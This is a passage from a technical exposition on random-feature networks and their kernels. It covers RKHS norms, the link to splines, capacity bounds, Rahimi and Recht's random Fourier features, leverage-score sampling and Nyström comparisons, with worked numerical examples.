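
where the minimum is over every c that represents f. The RKHS norm of the random-feature kernel is thus the smallest root-mean-square output weight that produces the function. Bach's textbook proves this for a finite set of units, where it amounts to finding the shortest weight vector, and E, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning*, give the general statement. Tian (2025), in *Ridge Kernel Averaging and Uniform Approximation*, extends it to a broader class of units and compares it with a norm that averages |c| instead of c². That other norm belongs to networks whose input weights are also free.

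The norm also bounds how wide a random network must be to approximate f. If each random unit has output weight a_j = c(w_j, b_j)/√m, the network's output at x is an average of m independent terms with mean f(x). If the activation stays between −1 and 1, the expected squared error is at most ‖f‖²/m. For a function with ‖f‖² = 8, the error with 800 units is therefore at most 0.01.

For step units on [−1, 1] we can find the minimum by hand. As in the earlier example, w is +1 or −1 with equal probability and b is uniform on [−1, 1]. A unit is then on either to the right or to the left of a threshold t, which is uniform on [−1, 1]. Let c₊(t) and c₋(t) be the weights of the two types. Then

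f(x) = ¼ ∫₋₁ˣ c₊(t) dt + ¼ ∫ₓ¹ c₋(t) dt,

and the mean square of the weights is ¼ ∫ (c₊² + c₋²) dt. Differentiating f gives c₊ − c₋ = 4f′. We can therefore write c₊ = h + 2f′ and c₋ = h − 2f′ for some function h, and the mean square becomes

2 ∫ f′(t)² dt + ½ ∫ h(t)² dt.

The only remaining condition on h is f(−1) + f(1) = ½ ∫ h(t) dt, which comes from evaluating f at the two ends. The smallest h with a given integral is constant, so h = f(−1) + f(1) and

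‖f‖² = 2 ∫ f′(x)² dx + [f(−1) + f(1)]².

*On the relationship between multivariate splines and infinitely-wide neural networks* (Bach, 2023) derives this formula for an interval of any length. Penalising the output weights of a wide step network therefore amounts to penalising the function's squared slope and pulling the average of its two end values towards zero.

An infinitely wide network of step units with an ℓ2 penalty on its output weights returns functions without jumps, because a function with a jump has infinite norm. Even a single hidden unit has infinite norm. In a network of width m, reproducing one unit requires a_j = √m for that unit and zero for the rest, so ‖a‖² = m, which grows without limit as the width increases.

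### Two training points

Take the inputs −0.5 and 0.5 with labels −1 and 1, and the step kernel k(x, y) = 1/2 − |x − y|/4. The kernel matrix has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.5). The label vector (−1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.25, so without a penalty α = (−4, 4) and

f(x) = 4k(x, 0.5) − 4k(x, −0.5) = |x + 0.5| − |x − 0.5|.

This function equals 2x between the two points and stays flat at −1 and 1 outside them. Its squared norm is yᵀK⁻¹y = 8. The slope formula also gives 2 × 4 = 8, because the slope is 2 over an interval of length 1 and the end values cancel.

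Other functions pass through the same two points. The straight line 2x over the whole interval has squared norm 16, because it keeps rising outside the data. The wavy function 2x + sin(2πx) has squared norm of about 95. A function that jumps from −1 to 1 at zero has infinite norm. A wide enough network could approximate any of these, but the vanishing penalty selects the function that is flat outside the data.

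With n = 2 and λ = 0.025, the penalty adds nλ = 0.05 to the eigenvalue 0.25, which multiplies the whole curve by 0.25/0.30. The fitted value at 0.5 falls from 1 to 0.833, and the squared norm falls from 8 to 5.56. The objective is 0.2 for the exact fit and 0.167 for the shrunken one. The penalty scales the curve without changing its shape because these labels are an eigenvector of the kernel matrix. For more general labels, the smooth components, which have large eigenvalues, barely shrink, while components with small eigenvalues shrink almost to zero.

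### ReLU units and splines

The same argument works for ReLU units, with one more derivative. The result has the form

‖f‖² = 2 ∫ f″(x)² dx + squared terms in the values and slopes of f at the two ends,

and the kernel is k(x, y) = 1/6 + xy/2 + |x − y|³/24. Each prediction is a weighted sum of such terms. Between neighbouring training inputs it is therefore a cubic polynomial, and the pieces join with matching slopes and curvatures. Statisticians call such a curve a cubic spline, and have long fitted noisy data with smoothing splines, which minimise squared error plus a multiple of ∫ f″².

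*How Implicit Regularization of ReLU Neural Networks Characterizes the Learned Function* (Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte, 2019) proves a version of this connection directly for trained networks. For networks with one input and a random first layer, it shows that an ℓ2 penalty on the output weights corresponds to a penalty on the second derivative of the function. As the width grows and the penalty vanishes, the network tends to a smooth spline through the data. The paper also shows that stopping gradient descent early corresponds to keeping a positive penalty. More generally, the penalty is a multiple of ∫ f″²/g for a weight function g. The step-unit calculation shows where such a weight comes from. If the random kinks have density p(x), the leading term of the norm is ∫ f″²/p, which for the uniform density ½ is the 2 ∫ f″² above. Where kinks are twice as dense, the same curvature adds half as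 much to the norm. The distribution of the random weights therefore determines where the fitted curve bends most easily.

The end terms can matter when there are few data points. A classical smoothing spline leaves straight lines unpenalised, so for the two training points it gives the line 2x. With the ReLU kernel, the minimum-norm interpolant is 2.1x − 0.4x³ between the points, and its squared norm is 9.6, against 16 for the straight line. It reaches 1.75 at x = 1, where the step network predicts 1. The two networks have the same data and the same penalty, so this difference of 0.75 at the edge of the interval comes only from the activation.

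Networks of practical width come reasonably close to these curves. Bach plots minimum-norm interpolants for 20, 100 and 200 random ReLU units beside the infinite-width one. The approximation is poor with 20 units and good with 200. According to *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020), gradient descent without an explicit penalty can also lead wide networks with one input to a cubic spline.

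### Many input dimensions

For inputs in a d-dimensional ball, Bach draws the direction w uniformly from the unit sphere and the offset b uniformly from an interval as wide as the ball. The RKHS is then a Sobolev space, a set of functions whose derivatives up to a certain order are square-integrable. The order is

(d + 1)/2 + α,

with α = 0 for step units and α = 1 for ReLU units. For d = 1 this gives one derivative for steps and two for ReLUs, as in the formulas above. For d = 10 it gives 5.5 and 6.5. (Fourier transforms give fractional orders a precise meaning.) For 784-pixel images and ReLU units it gives 393.5.

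In Fourier terms, the leading part of the squared norm weights a wave of frequency ω by ‖ω‖^(d + 1 + 2α). Doubling the frequency of a ripple in a ReLU network's output therefore multiplies its squared norm by about 16 when d = 1 and by about 8,192 when d = 10. The smoothness requirement applies even to functions of a single input coordinate. In one dimension, |x₁| has a kink that puts it just outside the RKHS of the ReLU kernel. In ten dimensions, a function of x₁ alone needs 6.5 square-integrable derivatives. The kernel treats all directions alike, so kernel methods cannot exploit a target's dependence on only one of them.

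Functions in the RKHS can approximate a function outside it, but their norm grows as the approximation improves, and functions with a larger norm take more data to learn. For targets assumed only to be Lipschitz, meaning that their slope is bounded, Bach's analysis bounds the excess test loss at order n^(−1/(2r)), where r is the Sobolev order. For ReLU units this is n^(−1/(d + 3)), so with ten inputs, halving the bound takes 8,192 times as many examples. The smoothness of the kernel causes only a small part of this difficulty, because no method can do better than n^(−1/(d + 2)) on all Lipschitz targets, which still means 4,096 times as many examples. The ℓ2 penalty does serious harm when the target has structure that another method could use, such as dependence on a few directions.

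### Le Roux and Bengio's kernel without regularisation

In 2007, Le Roux and Bengio, in *Continuous Neural Networks*, reported that a kernel of this type needs no penalty at all. They used sign units, which output −1 or +1, with directions v uniform on the sphere and offsets uniform on [−δ, δ], where δ is the largest length of any input in the data. For a fixed direction, the signs at x and y differ only if the threshold falls between the projections v·x and v·y. The expected product of the two signs is therefore 1 − |v·(x − y)|/δ. By symmetry, averaging over directions leaves only the distance between the inputs:

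k(x, y) = 1 − θ‖x − y‖, with θ ≈ √(2/(π(d − 1)))/δ.

Neal had found the same linear form as a local approximation for Gaussian input weights, and it is exact when the offsets are uniform. In one dimension on [−1, 1], the sign kernel is 1 − |x − y|, which is four times the step kernel, minus one.

Le Roux and Bengio then argued that θ, and with it δ, does not need tuning. If the model has a free constant term, the coefficients α sum to zero, so adding a constant to the kernel changes nothing. Multiplying the kernel by a constant has the same effect as dividing λ by that constant. In their experiments λ hardly mattered, and they always got the best results with λ = 0, where the scale of the kernel has no effect either.

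They compared the sign kernel with Gaussian kernels of several widths on handwritten digits (USPS, 7,291 training examples) and letters (LETTERS, 6,000). The table gives error rates in percent. For USPS, the validation columns are averages over ten runs. "Tiny λ" is 10⁻¹² for USPS and 10⁻⁹ for LETTERS.

| Data and kernel | Validation, λ = 10⁻³ | Validation, tiny λ | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPS, sign | 2.27 | 1.80 | 4.07 |
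| USPS, Gaussian, width 2 | 7.71 | 7.78 | 12.31 |
| USPS, Gaussian, width 4 | 1.72 | 2.10 | 4.07 |
| USPS, Gaussian, width 6 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 3.58 |
| LETTERS, sign | 5.36 | 5.22 | 5.5 |
| LETTERS, Gaussian, width 2 | 5.47 | 5.92 | 5.8 |
| LETTERS, Gaussian, width 4 | 4.97 | 12.50 | 5.3 |

The best Gaussian kernel has slightly lower test error than the sign kernel on both data sets. On USPS, though, Le Roux and Bengio had picked its settings on the test set. When they picked them on validation data, its test error was 4.0%, practically tied with the sign kernel. The kernels differ more clearly when the penalty is removed (third column). The test error of the Gaussian kernel of width 4 then rises, by a factor of 2.5 on LETTERS, while the sign kernel's falls a little on both data sets.

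This was an early case of a wide-network kernel that interpolates its training data and still predicts well, ten years before the random-label experiments drew wide attention to such behaviour. Even without explicit regularisation, the kernel favours smooth functions. With λ near zero, the method returns the interpolant of smallest norm, and for this kernel a small norm means a limited slope in one dimension and a Sobolev condition in higher dimensions. Both tasks have fairly clean labels, so the experiments do not show how interpolation would perform with noisy ones.

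Le Roux and Bengio conjectured why the kernel worked but did not test their explanation. A narrow Gaussian kernel separates close neighbours but gives distant examples almost no influence, while a wide one does the reverse. The sign kernel decreases linearly from zero distance, so close neighbours differ noticeably and distant examples still have influence.

### A capacity bound without the width

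The equivalence gives a first answer to the overfitting puzzle. The Rademacher complexity is a standard measure of the capacity of a set of functions. To compute it, we assign each training input a random sign ε_i, +1 or −1, find the function in the set that correlates best with those signs, and average that correlation over all random choices.

Take all functions f(x) = a·φ(x) with ‖a‖ ≤ B, where φ(x) lists the m features of x. The correlation with the signs is

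(1/n) Σ_i ε_i a·φ(x_i) = a·(1/n) Σ_i ε_i φ(x_i).

The best a points along the sum on the right and has length B, so the maximum is (B/n)‖Σ_i ε_i φ(x_i)‖. The signs are independent, so the cross terms of the squared length average out to zero, leaving Σ_i ‖φ(x_i)‖² = Σ_i k(x_i, x_i). The average correlation is therefore at most

B √(k_max/n),

where k_max is the largest value of k(x, x). The width m appears nowhere, and the bound holds for infinitely many features too. Widening the network adds features, but the factor 1/√m makes each one smaller, so the length of φ(x) stays about the same.

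In the two-point example, the interpolant has B² = 8 and the step kernel has k_max = 0.5. With 100 training inputs, the functions of at most this norm have a complexity of at most √(8 × 0.5/100) = 0.2. This bound is the same for a thousand hidden units or a billion, although the larger network has a million times as many weights. Whether a wide network overfits therefore depends on the length of its output-weight vector, and extra width can shorten the vector needed for an exact fit, as it did in the random ReLU fits to ten points.

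A positive penalty guarantees a finite B. Setting a = 0 gives an objective equal to the mean squared label, so the best a satisfies ‖a‖² ≤ (mean squared label)/λ. This bound is often loose. In the two-point example it is 40, while the actual value is 5.56.

E and colleagues combined the capacity bound with the approximation result for random units. For noise-free labels from a target f* in the RKHS, and a penalty proportional to the norm of the output weights, they proved that the test error is at most of order

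‖f*‖²/m + ‖f*‖/√n,

apart from logarithms and a term that depends on the largest value of c(w, b). More width shrinks the first part and leaves the second alone. For this model, then, a wider network has a better guarantee, in contrast to the classical U-shaped curve.

### When the bound is too loose

The bound on test error depends on the loss function as well as the complexity of 0.2. If the loss changes by at most G when a prediction changes by 1, Bach's textbook shows that the best fit with norm at most B has an expected test loss within 4GB√(k_max/n) of the best possible for that norm. For absolute error, G is 1, so the margin in the example is 0.8. This guarantee is barely informative, because with labels of −1 and 1, a network that always outputs zero has an absolute error of 1. Functions in this set can be as large as B√k_max = 2, so the slope of the squared error can be as large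 as 6. The margin is then 4.8, while the zero network's squared error is still 1. Reducing the squared-error margin to 0.05 takes about a million examples.

The bound also covers every function in the set at once. E and colleagues recall that the complexity limits the largest gap between training and test averages from below as well as from above, up to constant factors and sampling error. The bound therefore cannot be made much tighter for the worst function of a given norm. But ridge regression usually does not return the worst function, and the bound does not take this into account.

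Noisy labels weaken the bound most. If the labels are exact values of a target f* in the RKHS, the minimum-norm interpolant never has a larger norm than f*, because f* also fits the labels exactly. B then stays fixed as n grows, and the bound shrinks like 1/√n. If instead the labels at n equally spaced inputs on [−1, 1] have added noise with standard deviation 0.1, the step-kernel interpolant joins neighbouring labels by straight lines, which get steeper as the points get closer. The noise adds about 2 × 0.01 × (n − 1)² to the squared norm. For 100 examples this is about 196, and the complexity bound is about 1, which is large enough to allow a perfect match with random signs. For 10,000 examples the bound is about 10.

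At a random point between two training inputs, the interpolant mixes the noise in the two nearest labels. Averaged over positions, the resulting squared error against the true function is two thirds of the noise variance, or 0.0067, for any n. The interpolant's error therefore settles at a modest level as n grows, whereas the bound would suggest that interpolation becomes useless. A norm-based bound explains why width alone is harmless, but it cannot explain why fitting noisy labels exactly sometimes adds so little error.

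## From 2007: random features as a fast way to compute with kernels

The results so far start with a network and derive a kernel. Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, started with a kernel and approximated it with a finite network. Kernel methods were accurate but slow on large data sets. Training a nonlinear support vector machine on half a million examples could take days even on a powerful workstation, while linear models were fast. Rahimi and Recht therefore replaced the kernel with a finite number of random features and fitted a linear model to them. The result is a one-hidden-layer network with random input weights, and its kernel approaches the original one as the width goes to infinity.

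### The algorithm and its costs

To run kernel ridge regression with a kernel k in this way, we take three steps.

1. Write k as an expectation, k(x, y) = E[σ(w·x + b) σ(w·y + b)], for some activation σ and some distribution of (w, b).
2. Draw m pairs (w_j, b_j) from that distribution and compute the n by m matrix Φ with entries σ(w_j·x_i + b_j)/√m.
3. Solve (ΦᵀΦ + nλI)a = Φᵀy for the output weights a.

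By the matrix identity used in the finite-width proof, this is exact kernel ridge regression with the finite kernel k_m, so the only approximation is using k_m in place of k. This equivalence requires an ℓ2 penalty, as Celentano, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021) point out in *Minimum complexity interpolation in random features models*. With any other penalty, the fitted function depends on more about the features than their kernel.

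Suppose we have n = 100,000 examples and use m = 2,000 features. The costs compare as follows.

| | Kernel matrix | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Entries to store | n² = 10¹⁰ | nm = 2 × 10⁸ |
| Memory at double precision | 80 GB | 1.6 GB |
| Operations to solve, in order of magnitude | n³ = 10¹⁵ | nm² = 4 × 10¹¹ |

At 10¹² operations a second, solving the kernel system takes about 17 minutes and solving the feature system takes less than a second. With ten times as many examples, the kernel system takes a thousand times as long and the feature system ten times as long. Computing the features adds nmd operations, about 1.6 × 10¹¹ for 784-pixel images. Because ΦᵀΦ is a sum over examples, we can reduce memory further by adding it up in batches and storing only its 4 million entries, which take 32 MB.

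Predictions also take less computation. The kernel predictor compares a new input with all 100,000 training inputs, so we have to store them. The feature model needs only its 2,000 hidden units and their output weights.

### Random Fourier features

Step 1 is easy if we start from a network, since the activation and the weight distribution are given. Rahimi and Recht wanted to start from kernels that people already used, such as the Gaussian kernel, which depend only on the difference x − y. For these, a theorem of Bochner from harmonic analysis supplies the expectation. Let k be continuous and equal to 1 when x = y. Then k is positive-definite exactly when there is a probability distribution of frequencies ω, each a list of d numbers, such that

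k(x − y) = E[cos(ω·(x − y))].

One direction is quick to check. For a fixed ω, the double sum Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j cos(ω·(x_i − x_j)) equals (Σ_i c_i cos(ω·x_i))² + (Σ_i c_i sin(ω·x_i))², which is never negative, so its average over ω is never negative either. The converse is harder to prove, and it guarantees that the method works for every kernel of this type.

The distribution of ω is the Fourier transform of the kernel. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2s²), each coordinate of ω is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/s, so a narrower kernel gives higher frequencies. For the Laplacian kernel exp(−Σ_l |x_l − y_l|), each coordinate has a Cauchy distribution.

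Rahimi and Recht used the identity cos(u − v) = cos u cos v + sin u sin v to write the cosine of a difference as a sum of products of features. Each frequency then gives two features, cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x). We can instead use the single feature √2 cos(ω·x + b), with b uniform on [0, 2π]. The product of this feature at x and y is cos(ω·(x − y)) + cos(ω·(x + y) + 2b), and the last term averages to zero over b. The model is then a one-hidden-layer network with activation √2 cos u.

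For the Gaussian kernel we can compute the error at one pair of inputs exactly. Let τ be the distance between the inputs divided by s. The average of cos(ω·(x − y)) over D random frequencies has mean exp(−τ²/2) and variance (1 − exp(−τ²))²/(2D). For τ = 1 the kernel is 0.607, and with 1,000 frequencies (2,000 features) the standard deviation is 0.014. Using 2,000 single cosines with random b instead gives 0.019, because the extra term averages to zero only approximately. Both errors shrink like 1/√m, as for step units.

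Guaranteeing a small error at every pair of inputs at once takes more features. Rahimi and Recht proved that, for a fixed kernel and input region, on the order of (d/ε²) log(1/ε) frequencies are enough to keep the largest error below ε. Their proof covers the region with a fine grid, bounds the error at the grid points, and uses the smoothness of the cosines to bound it in between. For ten-dimensional inputs, a Gaussian kernel of width 1 and a region of diameter 2, the bound gives about 89,000 frequencies to keep every error below 0.1 with probability 99%. About 1,060 are enough for a single pair of inputs.

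### Rahimi and Recht's experiments

Rahimi and Recht also tested a second kind of feature, random binning. It lays a grid with random spacing and a random shift over each input coordinate and records which cell x falls into. Two points that are Δ apart on a line share a cell of width δ with probability max(0, 1 − Δ/δ). If δ has density δ exp(−δ), this probability averages to exp(−Δ), the Laplacian kernel. No distribution of δ gives the Gaussian kernel.

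They fed both kinds of feature into ridge regression and compared the results with those of the core vector machine (a fast approximate solver for kernel classifiers) and exact support vector machine solvers. The table gives the root-mean-square error relative to the size of the labels for the two regression tasks (CPU and Census), and the share of test examples misclassified for the two classification tasks.

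| Data set and examples | Fourier features | Binning features | Core vector machine | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, 6,500 | 3.6%, 20 s | 5.3%, 3 min | 5.5%, 51 s | 11%, 31 s |
| Census, 18,000 | 5%, 36 s | 7.5%, 19 min | 8.8%, 7.5 min | 9%, 13 min |
| Adult, 32,000 | 14.9%, 9 s | 15.3%, 1.5 min | 14.8%, 73 min | 15.1%, 7 min |
| Forest Cover, 522,000 | 11.6%, 71 min | 2.2%, 25 min | 2.3%, 7.5 h | 2.2%, 44 h |

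A fifth data set, of network intrusions, had 4.9 million examples but was so repetitive that training on 50 randomly chosen examples gave an error of about 8%.

The speed-up is large. On the first three data sets, 300 to 500 frequencies were enough to match or beat the other methods. On the CPU data set, the approximation's error was a third of the exact method's, which is odd for an approximation. The exact solvers minimise a different loss and may have had worse settings, so the table is better evidence about speed than about accuracy.

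Forest Cover was the clear failure for Fourier features, which made about five times as many errors as the exact solver even with 5,000 frequencies. Rahimi and Recht attributed this to the task, which amounts to memorising many local exceptions. Cosines suit tasks that need smooth interpolation between examples. Each cosine extends over the whole input space, so reproducing a local exception takes many of them, whereas a grid cell is already local.

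### Random units without a target kernel

A year later, in *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (2008), Rahimi and Recht did without a target kernel. They drew hidden units of any bounded form from any convenient distribution and fitted the output weights. This is the network of the earlier sections, and the units and their distribution determine its kernel.

Their theorem concerns functions f(x) = E[c(w) φ(x; w)], where φ(x; w) is the output of the random unit w and |c(w)| never exceeds a constant C. The RKHS norm limits the mean square of c instead of its maximum, so the RKHS is larger. For losses whose slope is bounded, the test error exceeds that of the best such function by at most a term of order

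C(1/√n + 1/√m).

The two terms balance only when m is about n. Then nm² is about n³, so random features are no faster than computing with the full kernel matrix.

The experiments used far fewer units than examples. Each unit was a decision stump, which outputs −1 or +1 depending on whether one randomly chosen input coordinate exceeds a random threshold. The experiments compared these random stumps with Adaboost, which adds stumps one at a time and picks each to correct the mistakes so far. Adaboost reached a low test error with fewer stumps, but random stumps caught up as their number grew, and they needed between a tenth and a thousandth of Adaboost's time for the same error. They caught up even on one of the three data sets, on recognising human activities, where about 200 of the 223 inputs were irrelevant and so roughly nine in ten random stumps were useless. On these three tasks, choosing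 hidden units carefully therefore reduced the number of units needed but did not save time.

### How many features are enough

Rudi and Rosasco (2016), in *Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features*, showed that for squared error the number can be much smaller than n. Their basic theorem makes four assumptions:

- The kernel is an expectation of products of features that are continuous and bounded.
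- The labels are bounded, or have noise without heavy tails.
- Some function in the RKHS attains the lowest test error possible there.
- The penalty is λ = 1/√n.

Then, for large enough n, using on the order of √n log n random features gives, with high probability, a test error within order 1/√n of that of the best function in the RKHS. Exact kernel ridge regression has the same guarantee, and no method can improve on this rate under these assumptions alone. Ignoring logarithms, the solving time falls from order n³ to n² and the memory from n² to n√n. For n = 100,000, √n log n is about 3,600.

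A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. By the earlier bound, m random units approximate a function f with a typical error of at most ‖f‖/√m. If the loss has bounded slope, the test loss can rise in proportion to this error, so limiting the rise to 1/√n takes m = n. With squared error, the rise is the square of the distance to the best function, which is at most ‖f‖²/m, so m = √n is enough. The actual proof is harder because it must also handle label noise and show that ridge regression finds a good combination of the units.

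The third assumption is strong in high dimensions, where the RKHS of a wide ReLU network contains only very smooth functions. The constants also matter. On Forest Cover, √n log n is about 9,500, and Rahimi and Recht used 10,000 features (5,000 frequencies), yet their error was far above the exact solver's. This is consistent with the theorem, which does not specify the constant for a particular problem or the error of a classifier, but it shows that √n log n features cannot be relied on to be enough.

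The number of features needed also depends on λ. Interpolation, the limit of small λ, requires at least n features. Celentano and colleagues cite a theorem that, in this regime and under certain assumptions on the features, slightly more than n features (n^(1+ε) for any positive ε) nearly match the kernel's test error. When m is close to n and the penalty is small, the test error can rise sharply.

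Rudi and Rosasco also treated easier problems, in which kernel ridge regression learns faster than 1/√n. Two numbers describe how easy a problem is. The first, γ, between 0 and 1, says how quickly the eigenvalues of the kernel decay: the i-th is of order i^(−1/γ), and a small γ means a small RKHS. The second, r, between ½ and 1, says how smooth the target is relative to the kernel, with r = ½ meaning only that it lies in the RKHS. The excess test error then falls like n^(−2r/(2r + γ)), and the number of features that suffices, up to logarithms, is

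n^((1 + γ(2r − 1))/(2r + γ)).

With γ = 1 and r = ½, the formula again gives √n features. With γ near 0, the error falls like 1/n for both r = ½ and r = 1, but r = ½ requires n features, which saves no computation, while r = 1 requires only √n. It is strange that a smaller RKHS can need more features, since it should be easier to approximate. Rudi and Rosasco suspected that the cause was drawing the features without regard to the data.

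### Leverage scores

A leverage score measures how hard it would be to do without a particular random unit. To define it, we need the kernel's eigenvalues μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ …, which are the limits of the eigenvalues of K/n as the number of examples grows, and the corresponding eigenfunctions. Ridge regression shrinks the component of the target along the i-th eigenfunction by the factor μ_i/(μ_i + λ). The sum of these factors,

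d(λ) = Σ_i μ_i/(μ_i + λ),

is the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions the fit can use. For the step kernel with inputs uniform on [−1, 1], it is close to 1/(2√λ). With 100,000 examples and λ = 1/√n it is only about 9, which makes it plausible that a few thousand features, or fewer, could do the work of the full kernel.

The leverage score of a unit is the sum, over all eigenfunctions, of the unit's squared component along the eigenfunction divided by μ_i + λ. It is large when the unit has a large component along an eigenfunction with a small eigenvalue. The average score over random units is d(λ). *On the Equivalence between Kernel Quadrature Rules and Random Feature Expansions* (Bach, 2015) proves that if the largest score is M, then 5M log(16M/δ) random units are enough, with probability 1 − δ, to approximate every function of RKHS norm at most 1 with a mean squared error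 of at most 4λ.

If a few units have scores far above the average, uniform sampling needs many units to include them reliably. Bach instead draws units with probability proportional to their leverage score and divides each feature by the square root of its relative probability, which leaves the kernel unchanged. The largest score then equals the average, d(λ). Up to logarithmic factors, no other choice of units can do substantially better.

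The right distribution for this sampling depends on λ, so units drawn for one penalty may not suit a smaller one. It is also hard to compute, because estimating a unit's score from the training data means evaluating vᵀ(K + nλI)⁻¹v, where v lists the unit's outputs on the examples. This requires the matrix inverse that random features are supposed to avoid. Bach proposed estimating the distribution from a large pool of candidate units instead.

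### Step units against cosines

One kernel can have several random-feature expansions with very different leverage scores. Bach's 2023 paper on splines compares two expansions of the step kernel on [−1, 1], one using the random step units that define it and the other using cosines. Two inputs in the interval are at most 2 apart, so we can set the kernel to zero beyond that distance without changing any value we need. The cosine frequencies then have density sin²(ω)/(πω²), which we can sample by drawing Cauchy variables and rejecting some of them.

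Bach computed the leverage scores of both expansions in closed form. For step units, the largest score grows like 1/(2√λ) as λ shrinks, the same as the effective dimension, so drawing step units uniformly is about as good as leverage sampling. For cosines, the largest score grows like 1/(2λ). The average score is the same in both cases because it depends only on the kernel. The cosines with the highest scores have very high frequencies, which the sampler rarely draws but which are needed to fit fine detail.

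For λ = 1/√n with n = 100,000, the largest score is about 10 for step units and 158 for cosines. The formula in Bach's 2015 paper then gives about 480 step units or 9,800 cosines as enough for its guarantee to hold with 99% probability. Both are upper bounds on the number needed, so they do not prove that cosines need twenty times as many.

Bach therefore tested the difference by interpolation, with λ set to zero, where it should be largest. He drew 20 inputs uniformly from [−1, 1] and gave them independent normal labels. For a range of m, he measured the distance between the full kernel's minimum-norm interpolant and that of each random-feature version, averaging over 20 draws of the inputs. The step units came closer to the kernel's interpolant than the cosines did. Because the labels are pure noise, fine detail matters a lot in this test, so the difference should be smaller for a smooth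 target with a positive penalty. Bach derived the leverage scores only for this kernel in one input dimension. In experiments with other kernels that have equivalent norms, he reported the same weakness of Fourier features.

### Better sampling

Much of the later work tries to get the same accuracy from fewer or cheaper features. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Random Features for Kernel Approximation*, survey more than a dozen methods. Some keep the distribution of each frequency and change how the frequencies relate to each other. Independent random frequencies can point in nearly the same direction by chance and then duplicate each other's work. Orthogonal random features avoid this by taking d directions at right angles and drawing their lengths separately, so that each frequency still has the right Gaussian distribution. In high dimensions, the variance of the kernel estimate for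 a block of d frequencies falls to a fraction of about

1 − τ⁴exp(−τ²)/(1 − exp(−τ²))²

of its former value. This is 0.08 for inputs one kernel width apart (τ = 1) and 0.70 at two widths, so the gain is largest for close neighbours.

Other methods reduce the time needed to compute each feature. Computing m features of one input with d coordinates normally takes md multiplications. Fastfood replaces the random matrix with a product of diagonal matrices and Hadamard matrices, which have entries ±1 and a fast multiplication algorithm. This reduces the time to order m log d and the memory for the weights from order md to order m. For d = 784 that is roughly 80 times fewer operations, constants aside, but the variance of the kernel estimate may be larger.

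Data-dependent methods use the training examples to choose the features. Leverage sampling is one such method. Another draws a large pool of features and keeps between 100 and 1,000 that suit the labels. A third learns the frequency distribution, so it learns a kernel as well as computing with one.

A more accurate approximation of the kernel does not always give better predictions, and Liu and colleagues treat the reason as a partly open question. Leverage scores suggest a partial explanation. The error of k_m at a typical pair of inputs weights errors in every direction equally, while the prediction depends mostly on the directions that the penalty does not shrink much.

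### Where Nyström approximation does better

The main alternative to random features is the Nyström method. It picks m training inputs as landmarks and uses a new input's similarities to them, after a linear transformation, as its features. Solving takes about as much computation with either method. Unlike random features, Nyström features come from the data, so they describe the region where the inputs lie.

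Rudi and Rosasco compared how many features each method needs to match the learning rate of the full kernel. In the basic 1/√n setting, both need about √n. On easier problems the Nyström method can need fewer. The table applies their formulas to the step kernel in one dimension, for which γ = ½, with 100,000 examples and without constants or logarithms. The figures for step units use Bach's finding that their largest leverage score grows like 1/√λ. The theorem does not strictly cover step units, because they are not continuous, so the numbers are only a guide.

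| Method | Target only in the RKHS (r = ½) | Smoother target (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine features | 2,200 | 1,000 |
| Step features | 46 | 1,000 |
| Nyström, uniform landmarks | 2,200 | 100 |
| Nyström, landmarks by leverage score | 46 | 10 |

For the target that is only just in the RKHS, good sampling matters, but the choice between random features and landmarks does not. For the smoother target, 10 to 100 times fewer landmarks than random features are enough, and sampling the random features better does not help. All these numbers are sufficient, but nobody had proved that so many random features are necessary. Rudi and Rosasco tested their formula for features with the best possible leverage scores on spline kernels. For n between 1,000 and 10,000, they recorded how many features brought the excess error within 5% of the full kernel's. The formula predicts that this number grows like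 n^(1/3) in one setup and √n in the other, and the measurements agreed within one standard deviation over 100 repetitions.

Comparing the two methods at equal numbers of features is somewhat unfair to random features, because a Nyström model also has to store its landmarks and an m by m matrix. Liu and colleagues report a study in which random features, stored at low precision, generalised better than Nyström when both methods had the same memory. Random features are also easier to use when data arrive in a stream, since we can fix them before seeing any examples.

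### Later uses

Random features have spread well beyond ridge regression. One use is in Transformers, the networks behind most language models. Their attention step compares every token of a text with every other through the similarity exp(u·v), where u and v are vectors computed from the two tokens. Since

exp(u·v) = exp(‖u‖²/2) · exp(‖v‖²/2) · exp(−‖u − v‖²/2),

this is a rescaled Gaussian kernel, and random features can approximate it. A text of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰ pairs, as many as the kernel matrix in the cost comparison. With 2,000 features per token, the computation needs two matrices of 2 × 10⁸ entries, and its cost grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square.

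Ma, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Learning Expressive Random Feature Models via Parametrized Activations*, keep the input weights random but learn the activation. They write σ as a weighted sum of N fixed bumps or spline pieces and fit those N weights together with the m output weights. With N = 16 the model outperformed standard random-feature models on various tasks, and bumps were three times as efficient to compute as splines. They prove that the number of random features needs to grow only like √n, but their bound on the approximation error shrinks like 1/√m, which is n^(−1/4) for m = √n, so the guarantee is weaker than Rudi and Rosasco's. Because the activation determines the kernel, the labels now influence which kernel the model uses. However, the output now depends on products of the two sets of learned weights, so solving a single linear system no longer gives the best fit.

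## 2014 to 2017: an ℓ2 penalty on both layers no longer gives a kernel

The kernel results so far assume that the input weights stay at their random starting values. In practice people train both layers, often with weight decay, which is an ℓ2 penalty on all the weights. Training this way is not a kernel method for any choice of kernel. The proof takes only a few lines of algebra, which came out of an experiment on width.

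### Test error past the point of a perfect fit

For *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014), Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro trained one-hidden-layer ReLU networks of increasing width on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They shrank every image to 100 pixels and used 50,000 training images from MNIST and 40,000 from CIFAR-10. They applied no penalty and trained with stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples.

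At first both the training error and the test error fell as the networks grew. On MNIST, 32 hidden units (3,520 weights) were enough to classify every training image correctly. The test error kept falling beyond that size, whereas the classical advice predicts that it would rise. It did not rise even when the network had more weights than training images, which on MNIST happens at about 455 units.

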